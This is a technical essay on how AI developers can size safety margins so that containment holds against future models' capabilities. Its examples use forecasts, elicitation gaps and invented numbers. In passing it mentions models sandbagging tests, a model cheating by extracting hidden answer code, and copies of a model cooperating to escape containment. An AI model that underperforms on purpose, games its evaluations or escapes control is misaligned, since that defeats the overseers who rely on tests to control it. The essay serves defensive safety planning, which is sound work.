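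The developer can reasonably use a narrower margin if every step has improved steadily over several models, partial scores have predicted whole-task results before, and the training data and methods are largely unchanged. Without that evidence, adding half an order of magnitude would be arbitrary. PaLM's score on Word in Context jumped within a single tenfold increase, and in the broken-curve example a tenfold increase had the effect of a millionfold one. The developer would do better to assume that the finished model will have the skill and choose containment that works even if it does. If the developer adds a numerical allowance instead, it has to give large forecast errors more weight than a bell curve would when calculating the margin.

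Planning for every missing skill at once would take a lot of resources, so the developer has to rank them. If a model has a 20% chance of learning any one missing step in the next run, a task blocked by one step has a 20% chance of becoming possible. The chance is about 0.03% for a task blocked by five independent steps, so the task with one missing step needs the wider margin. The ranking is less reliable if the missing steps have a common cause, because a general improvement, such as better recovery from mistakes, could let the model learn all five in the same run.

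## Allowing for gains after pretraining and for incomplete testing

A developer can correctly forecast a pretrained model's capabilities and still underestimate the final system, because the developer will then train the model further, connect it to tools, let it reason for longer and perhaps run many copies at once. The forecast itself may also be too low if tests of earlier models missed some of what those models could do. The safety margin needs to allow for both sources of error.

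### Converting a gain into training compute

Researchers can express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve the score by the same amount. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches, with some technique, a score that would otherwise take compute $C'$, the gain is

$$G = \frac{C'}{C}$$

and $\log_{10} G$ is the gain in orders of magnitude. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied this measure to techniques that other researchers had published. In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion that had taken about 26 times the compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 26, or 1.4 orders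 of magnitude.

A developer can calculate the gain for its own model if it has fitted a curve to earlier ones. With the direct formula for forecasting task scores from compute, a technique that raises the success rate from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$ has a gain of

$$G = \left(\frac{\ln Q_0}{\ln Q_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, going from 20% to 35% is a gain of about 4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude.

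The table shows some of the 2023 estimates.

| Technique | Gain where it helped most | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
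| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | More than 67 | About 10% | Unchanged |

Some of these techniques are now routine, so a developer shouldn't add the old figures to a forecast for a new model. Some of the gains are large only because extra compute helped so little. If ten times the compute adds 2 points to a score, a technique that adds 4 points is equivalent to 100 times the compute, but it is equivalent to only 1.6 times the compute if the tenfold increase adds 20 points. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques used together gain much less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check.

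### Post-training and reinforcement learning

METR's *Measuring post impact enhancements* (2024) is an early measurement of how much post-training improves a model. On 195 fairly easy agent tasks, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30%. That difference was about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting would probably have narrowed the gap.

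Reinforcement learning on reasoning has since added more. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its probable base model. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the gain was about 9. Other pairs of models and other tests gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10, although the extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute. In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from the longer reasoning that followed it. The estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base.

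A gain of 10 is one order of magnitude, the same as the tenfold training run in the earlier examples. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no gain, and the largest gains came in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Hacking is probably similar.

The gain can also grow with the model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly fixed number of points to the success rate, and this number was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. A developer that measures the gain on its present model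 may therefore underestimate it for the next one. But pretraining loss was a good predictor of the success rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so a developer may be able to forecast the two stages together.

Testing a model before reinforcement learning gives only partial warning of its later abilities. On easy chess puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent. Chess is very different from hacking, but Shen and colleagues found the same link between pretraining and later gains in a language model trained on mathematics.

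### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and divide up its work. Its measured effect varies a lot. GPT-4's success rate rose from 30% to 38% when METR improved its own scaffolding and tools, but the difference could be due to chance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a larger effect on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. In late 2024, the average success rate with the best scaffolding was almost 40% higher than that of the best model with minimal scaffolding.

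AISI saw signs that the difference was shrinking by 2025, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no difference. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did not appear to do better with their developers' own specialized coding software than with METR's general-purpose scaffolding. One plausible reason is that developers now train models to do much of what the software used to do for them.

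For a model that already works well as an agent, the allowance for better general scaffolding can probably be small. Specialized tools for a dangerous task could still make the model much better at that task, and programming benchmarks wouldn't show the improvement.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A model can also achieve more if it has longer to work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit for each hacking task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI had estimated with the lower limit, an equal gain would take about 13 months of model progress.

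AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over 5 points per doubling. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford it.

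A low token limit understates a model's ability most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a high limit. Over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so an allowance based on the present model will again tend to be too small for its successor.

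The effect of raising the limit on inference compute depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tried limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Scores kept rising well past the usual limit in mathematics and in work at a computer terminal, but every model's scores leveled off early on a set of medical conversations. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so an attacker who tailored the set-up to one task could probably gain more.

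### Many copies working together

If one copy of a model has a 1% chance of escaping and 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The chance would be lower if the copies all got stuck at the same point. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks in which the model works in a persistent computer environment, as it would during an escape.

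Copies that coordinate, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, may do better than separate ones. Most such groups have relied on clever prompts, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a forecast that developers will train agents to cooperate. This kind of gain is hard to convert into training compute, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the comparison fails when no amount of training compute would let an unaided model do the task. A developer would do better to test its containment directly against as many cooperating copies as it plans to run.

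### Tests that read too low

A weak test set-up is the most common reason for a low score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with a better set-up, which the research organization Apollo Research calls the "evals gap". Poor scaffolding can also make a model look worse. In METR's 2024 tests, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one did with the same model.

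Testers correct for this through elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. But it notes that there is no clear stopping point, because someone can always find another improvement.

Refusals can hide a model's skills. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on hazardous chemistry. The model correctly answered 70–75% of questions that were harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, but complied with only 10–15% of openly dangerous requests. To account for hidden skills, Anthropic's 2025 policy requires tests on a version without safety training. The correction for refusals may need to be larger for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that,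 in the two model families it covered, removing safeguards increased dangerous capability more in larger models, although it measured that capability only indirectly.

A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, can also score low because it hasn't had its final fine-tuning. Anthropic (2023) planned to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them. That may not be enough, since Shen and colleagues found that checkpoints with less pretraining improved more slowly under the same reinforcement learning. The developer should therefore estimate the gain from fine-tuning using a fully pretrained model rather than the checkpoint.

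A model might also recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI reported that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of models trying it on their own. Testers can look for scores well below the trend, compare results on easily recognized tests with results on tests that resemble normal use, and train the model to do its best on the task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

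A developer can use its existing models to estimate the effects of weak prompting, refusals and unfinished training, and add an allowance for each to the safety margin. Sandbagging has no typical size, because a model that can hide part of a skill may be able to hide all of it, so adding half an order of magnitude would not protect against it. The developer needs separate evidence that the model isn't holding back.

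### How policies have set the allowance

Anthropic's 2023 policy set the allowance at 1% of the training budget, spent on the best fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and prompting known at the time. Anthropic also planned new tests every three months to catch improvements in these techniques. If it found it had underestimated a released model, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

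The 1% rule is easy to state, but the compute a technique uses is a poor guide to the size of its gain. The verifier used about 0.05% of the training compute and gave a gain of more than 26-fold, while some reasoning training might use more than 1% and so fall outside the rule. One percent also covers more each year as training budgets grow.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used time instead, requiring a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model's effective compute had not risen enough to require one. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it did not "yet have a metric to estimate the impact of these improvements more precisely". The assessment also had to leave headroom for changes that a moderately well-funded group could make in the following months, using either Anthropic's own fine-tuning products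 or stolen weights. Anthropic acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate and relied on informal forecasts.

The six-month rule determines when to test again but not how large the headroom should be. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes AI companies regularly finding improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. It takes about 13 of the smallest improvements, multiplied together, to equal one of the largest. A developer that bases its headroom on an ordinary six months will therefore have far too little in the rare period that brings something like reasoning training.

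Other allowances are less explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% on this point because its "safety buffer" seemed meant to cover later gains, but the framework didn't explain how to size it. METR left a margin in its conclusion about GPT-5 by judging that further incremental development of similar models was also unlikely to pose certain serious risks. That judgment applies to the next model only if it is an incremental improvement.

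### Avoiding double counting

A developer can also make the allowance too large by adding gains that the forecast already includes. For example, the capability boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted includes much of the benefit of post-training. Counting that benefit twice would cause a small error on a knowledge test such as MMLU-Pro but a large one in mathematics, where post-training raises scores much more.

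The need for a fine-tuning allowance also depends on how effective compute is defined. Anthropic's 2023 definition included progress in fine-tuning, so a separate allowance could count the same gains twice. Its 2025 definition covered only the pretrained model's performance, so the allowance could be necessary. Published rates of progress can also lead to double counting. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. A developer shouldn't add this to a forecast that already allows for better pretraining methods, because the estimate doesn't separate pretraining gains from post-training gains.

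The containment test may already account for some gains. If the model that tested the containment had the new tools and the higher token limit, its failure to escape is evidence of the containment's strength against a model with both. The developer should then leave those gains out of the allowance to avoid counting them twice.

A forecast fitted only to data from before reasoning models would make the opposite error, because it would miss the gains they brought. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and have since improved two to three times faster than other models.

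### Choosing the allowance

A developer can start by listing every difference between the models behind its forecast and the most capable system the safeguard will face before the next full test. It then crosses out gains that the forecast or the tested limit already includes, and measures the rest together on its best existing model. The allowance in orders of magnitude is

$$A = \log_{10} G_{\text{now}} + \log_{10} G_{\text{later}} + E$$

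where $G_{\text{now}}$ is the joint gain from methods the developer already plans to use, $G_{\text{later}}$ is a pessimistic estimate of what people will discover before the next test, and $E$ is the amount by which its tests read too low. If it can't measure the planned methods together, it can multiply their separate gains, which will usually be cautious.

On the invented number line from the beginning, the forecast is 1.0 and the tested limit is 1.5. The forecast comes from post-trained models, so it already includes ordinary post-training. The new model will also have longer reinforcement learning, better tools and a higher token limit, none of which the developer used when it tested the containment. Taken separately, these improvements give gains of 2, 1.3 and 3 times, which multiply to 7.8, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. Used together, they raise the present model's success rate from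 20% to 35%, which is equivalent to a gain of about 4 times, so the developer uses 0.6 instead of 0.9. It adds 0.3 for a possible doubling before the next test and 0.1 for skill that its testers missed.

The allowance of 1.0 raises the expected capability to 2.0, which turns the apparent margin of 0.5 into a shortfall of 0.5. If the developer had also added a tenfold gain for ordinary post-training, it would have calculated a shortfall of 1.5 and might have delayed the run to build containment it didn't need.

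The allowance should differ between safeguards. For containment, the developer can reduce it by limiting the model's tools, tokens and number of copies. The developer cannot impose these limits on a thief, who can keep improving a stolen model long after the next scheduled test.

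## Estimating forecast error from past forecasts

The allowance for later gains covers improvements that a developer can foresee. A forecast can also be wrong for reasons nobody foresaw, and the best guide to the size of those errors is how wrong similar forecasts have been before. To build a record, the developer collects past forecasts, notes when each was made and what the forecaster knew at the time, and compares them with the outcomes. If forecast $i$ was $f_i$ and the outcome was $y_i$, the error is

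$$e_i = y_i - f_i$$

A positive error means the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction. The bias $b$ is the average error, and the spread $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors around that average:

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - b)^2}$$

A developer can correct a steady bias by shifting its next forecast. It can't correct the spread, so the margin has to cover it.

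### Separating bias from spread

At the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by the publication AI Digest, forecasting the best benchmark scores that AI would reach by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The table shows the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The last column converts each error into units of capability, using the S-shaped benchmark formula with $a$ set to 1.

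| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

The bias is 6.6 points and the spread is 12.1 points, or 0.27 and 0.68 in capability units. The 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified is about as large in capability units as the 13-point error on OSWorld, because SWE-bench Verified was closer to saturation.

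Four cases are too few to establish a bias. The 95% range for the bias runs from about −13 to +26 points, so these forecasters may have had no general tendency to guess low. But the largest underestimate was on the hacking benchmark, which is the most relevant to containment.

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect only because two errors canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. A developer who didn't separate the forecasts by date would conclude that people could forecast this benchmark very accurately.

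### Checking the stated ranges

Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain the result. On the five AI benchmarks in the survey (the four above and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems), the share that did varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%.

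The average comes from 684 ranges for only five results. Everyone who forecast Cybench was predicting the same number, so the survey provides something closer to five cases than 684. That makes the average limited evidence of the excellent calibration it suggests, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasters' probabilities imply.

The ranges did worst on the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies, where only 58% contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, so much of the problem was that forecasts were biased low. If the errors followed a bell curve with no bias, a developer could correct the ranges by making them about 1.6 times as wide, but here widening them in both directions would have added low figures that were never likely. When setting a safety margin, the developer should separately count how often results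 landed above the range, because those errors endanger a safeguard.

The spread of experts' best guesses understates their uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A developer that used only the spread of its staff's best guesses would capture about 70% of the full standard deviation, since $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Even the full standard deviation reflects only what the experts believe, so the developer still has to check it against outcomes.

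Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers in 2025, a question closer to whether a model will cross a capability threshold. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The weapons forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but Epoch AI read the forecasters' reasons and found that many had underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

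### What forecasting tournaments and Todd's scoring found

Earlier forecasters had underestimated AI by more. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) made predictions about AI progress and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at four AI results, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance on average, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

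The same tournament shows why a developer needs a record specific to AI. Its forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) similarly reports that forecasts on about a million questions from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

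The tournament's individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially. A developer could therefore record a simple extrapolation and a group median alongside its main forecast, and see which is most accurate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd, who writes about AI, had been more optimistic than most but had still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models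 had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was off by 62 points, while the median forecast for 2025 on the same benchmark had been off by less than one. A developer that used the bias and spread from the 2025 survey, and assumed that errors follow a bell curve, would have put the chance of an error that large at less than 1 in 100,000. The comparison is loose because Todd was one person forecasting somewhat further ahead, but it shows how badly a short record can understate the possible error.

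Todd's own 80% ranges contained the result in three cases out of five. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because even calibrated 80% ranges would miss at least two of five results about a quarter of the time. But in both misses, the forecast was far too low. Todd attributes the early errors mainly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Many of the forecasts were a compromise between the old and new trends, and progress followed the new one.

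According to Todd, AI company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Progress was also 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. A developer's staff may forecast more like company leaders than like the public, so the developer should score their forecasts separately instead of assuming they share the public's bias.

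### Comparing task-length trends with the models of 2026

Time horizons allow a test of trend extrapolation without expert judgment. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the length of task models complete half the time (the 50% horizon) had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which puts o3's at roughly 22 minutes.

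A year of growth at that rate would have given

$$22 \times 2^{365/204} \approx 76 \text{ minutes}$$

Claude Mythos Preview came out about a year after o3, and METR measured its 80% horizon at 186 minutes. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of about 2.4. Even a doubling time of 166 days would have given only about 100 minutes.

At the old rate, models would have needed almost nine more months to reach 186 minutes. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's 2026 policy, nine months of growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude. An error of that size would exceed the margin of 0.5 on the invented number line.

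A forecaster who used only recent models would have come much closer. After METR updated its tasks, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At 131 days, o3's 22 minutes would have grown to about two and a half hours in a year. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that o3 was above the long-run trend and that progress might have sped up. Most of the error therefore seems to come from choosing the wrong trend, as in Todd's forecasts.

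A close fit to past data couldn't settle that choice. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes METR's conclusion that growth is exponential, notes that METR's line had an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But $R^2$ measures how well a line describes the models used to fit it, while measuring forecast error requires results from later models.

Experts also forecast progress at close to the old pace. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Before the survey closed, METR published its result for Mythos Preview, which almost reached the year-end forecast with more than seven months to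 go.

### Developers' forecasts for their own models

The forecast error for a single training run could be smaller or larger than the error for the whole field. It could be smaller because forecasts of the field include uncertainty about how much computing power companies will buy and when they will release their models, which a developer largely knows for its own run. It could be larger because the best score in the field comes from whichever company did best, so it can keep rising steadily even if one company's model is a surprise.

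A better record would compare developers' forecasts with how their own finished models performed. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-4, and Marin has done so for its open models, but these cover loss and ordinary benchmarks. They give little idea of how accurately a developer can forecast a model's ability to hack or help with weapons.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to forecast internally, before each training run, what the model would be capable of and how likely it was to reach the next safety level. It called these forecasts "not hard commitments" and intended them to inform people such as its executives or board. Anthropic also promised to publish test results after release where possible, but it didn't promise to publish the forecasts, and outsiders can't calculate the forecast error from the results alone.

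Developers could build a useful record much faster by sharing their forecasts and results. A developer that trains two frontier models a year would need ten years to collect 20 cases, and its methods would have changed substantially by then. Five such developers together could collect 20 cases in two years. They could seal their forecasts before training and share them afterwards.

### Results that are hard to score

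The measured result used to check a forecast can be uncertain. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a correction to the statistical method lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. That is small compared with a factor of 2.4, though it would slightly change the trend as well as the level. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. For such a model, the developer should record a range of outcomes rather than a single one.

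Saturated benchmarks make forecasting look easier than it is. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and a forecast of 97% can't be more than 3 points too low, however capable the new model is. The developer should leave such forecasts out of the record or replace the benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure, so good replacements may be scarce.

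### Errors that repeat and biases that reverse

Past errors are often related, because the same mistaken assumption affects many forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes being surprised by how capable two new models were, and then being surprised again by the next one. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts provide as much information about the bias as

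$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

A bias can also disappear or reverse. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the view that people had repeatedly overhyped AI and that forecasters should correct for this. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared expert forecasts from 2016 with progress over the next six years and judged them "just right" overall. Language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Anyone still lowering forecasts to correct for hype would have been even more surprised.

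The opposite correction could fail in the same way. Adding the 20-point error on Cybench to the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have given 108%, which is above the maximum score. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some AI Futures Project staff forecast Cybench particularly well but did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

The direction of the next reversal is unclear. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that estimate is right, a forecast that is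 nine months too slow now misses about 1.4 orders of magnitude of progress instead of 0.7.

If a developer doubts that a bias will continue, it can leave the forecast unchanged and include the bias in the typical error, which is then roughly $\sqrt{b^2 + s^2}$. With the 2025 figures, this gives 13.7 points instead of 12.1. The developer should be more willing to raise a forecast because earlier ones were too low than to lower one because they were too high, since underestimating capability is the more dangerous mistake.

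## Calculating the margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) requires a safety margin but gives no number for it. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The margin appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which concerns only the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

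Measure 4.1 requires a developer that signs the Code to define tiers for each major danger. Tiers are measurable levels of capability, much like capability thresholds, and at least one must lie above the current model's level. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment. It must also allow for errors in the assessment, such as tests that draw out too little of a model's skill, and the Code also cites the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Finally, it must allow for the possibility that someone circumvents, switches off or subverts the safeguards.

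Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate in writing when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but a distribution is more useful for sizing a margin. If a developer sees a 10% chance of passing the next tier within four months, and its next model will be ready in four months, it is in effect estimating a 10% chance that this model will exceed the level covered by any safeguard tested only up to that tier.

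Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This goes into a report due to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Code's rule on acceptable risk also covers development, but regulators may not see the margin for containment until the training run is over, and the public may see only a summary.

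The Code also lets signatories estimate risks in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore comply without ever calculating a margin.

### How developers describe their margins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code. It mentions "appropriate safety margins" twice but gives no size for them, no method for calculating them, and no timeline for reaching higher tiers. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. When OpenAI published the summary in May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

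As one example of a margin, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Both precautions are sensible, but the size of the resulting margin depends on the tests. A developer will act early if its tests can rule out very little, but will have no margin if they wrongly appear to rule out a danger. This approach also applies only to a model that already exists, so a developer can't use it to decide how large a training run to start.

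Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on a safety buffer below its critical capability levels. Google says it may adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate, but doesn't say how large the buffer needs to be.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to train a model with 6.3 times the effective compute of its present one, an increase of 0.80 orders of magnitude. Its security team has let the present model attack the containment with far more help than a model would normally have, and uses the results to estimate the tested limit at 1.50. The developer expects better tools and further training to add 0.30 before the next full assessment. It bases the standard deviation of each estimate on its record of past errors, or on judgment where it has no record.

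| Quantity | Estimate | Standard deviation | Matching uncertainty in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested limit | 1.50 | 0.20 | Effectiveness of safeguards |
| Planned scale-up | 0.80 | 0.25 | Errors in the assessment |
| Later gains | 0.30 | 0.20 | Changes in the source of risk |

The expected capability is 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10, so the margin is

$$m = 1.50 - 1.10 = 0.40$$

This is a factor of 2.5 in effective compute. If the three errors are independent, their squares add, as they did for the beam, and the total spread is

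$$s = \sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.38$$

If the errors also follow a bell curve, the exceedance probability, which is the chance that the model turns out more capable than the tested limit, is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right) = \Phi(-1.06) \approx 14\%$$

In this case, a 2.5-fold margin still leaves about a one in seven chance that the model will become too capable for its containment.

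Suppose the developer will accept only a 1% chance. On a bell curve, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the margin must be 2.33 × 0.38, or about 0.88 orders of magnitude (a factor of 7.6). After the allowance for later gains, the tested limit leaves 1.20 orders of magnitude for the scale-up and the margin together. A margin of 0.88 leaves 0.32 for the scale-up, so the developer can train with only 2.1 times the present model's effective compute instead of the planned 6.3 times. To keep that plan, it would have to raise the tested limit by 0.48, which means showing that the containment works against models with three times the effective compute.

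The developer could also combine the two. If it raised the tested limit by 0.24, it could train with 3.6 times the present model's effective compute.

These figures assume that the forecast for a small run is as uncertain as the forecast for a large one, which is probably too pessimistic. If the error shrank in proportion to the scale-up, the developer could train with 2.9 times the present effective compute, rather than 2.1. But some errors don't shrink with the run, since a new training method can surprise its developer at any size.

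Better evidence also allows a larger run. If the developer halved the standard deviation of its forecast, it could train with 3.0 times the present effective compute and still have only a 1% chance of passing the limit. Halving the uncertainty about the containment instead would allow 2.6 times. Improving the forecast helps more because the forecast is the largest source of uncertainty, contributing 44% of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation).

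### Errors with a common cause

The calculation treats the three errors as unrelated, but a developer that underestimates a new training method could easily make two of them at once. The pretrained model would be better than forecast, and it would also gain more from the reinforcement learning that follows. If the forecast error and the later-gains error have a correlation of 0.5, the total spread becomes

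$$s = \sqrt{0.1425 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.20} \approx 0.44$$

where 0.1425 is the sum of the three squares from before. The exceedance probability rises from 14% to about 18%. For a 1% chance, the margin has to be 1.02, which leaves room for a run with only 1.5 times the present effective compute.

Weak testing can add the third error, because it makes the model look less capable and the containment look stronger. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, all in the dangerous direction, the exceedance probability is 23%. The 1% margin is then 1.24, slightly more than the 1.20 available, so the developer can't train a more capable model without better containment.

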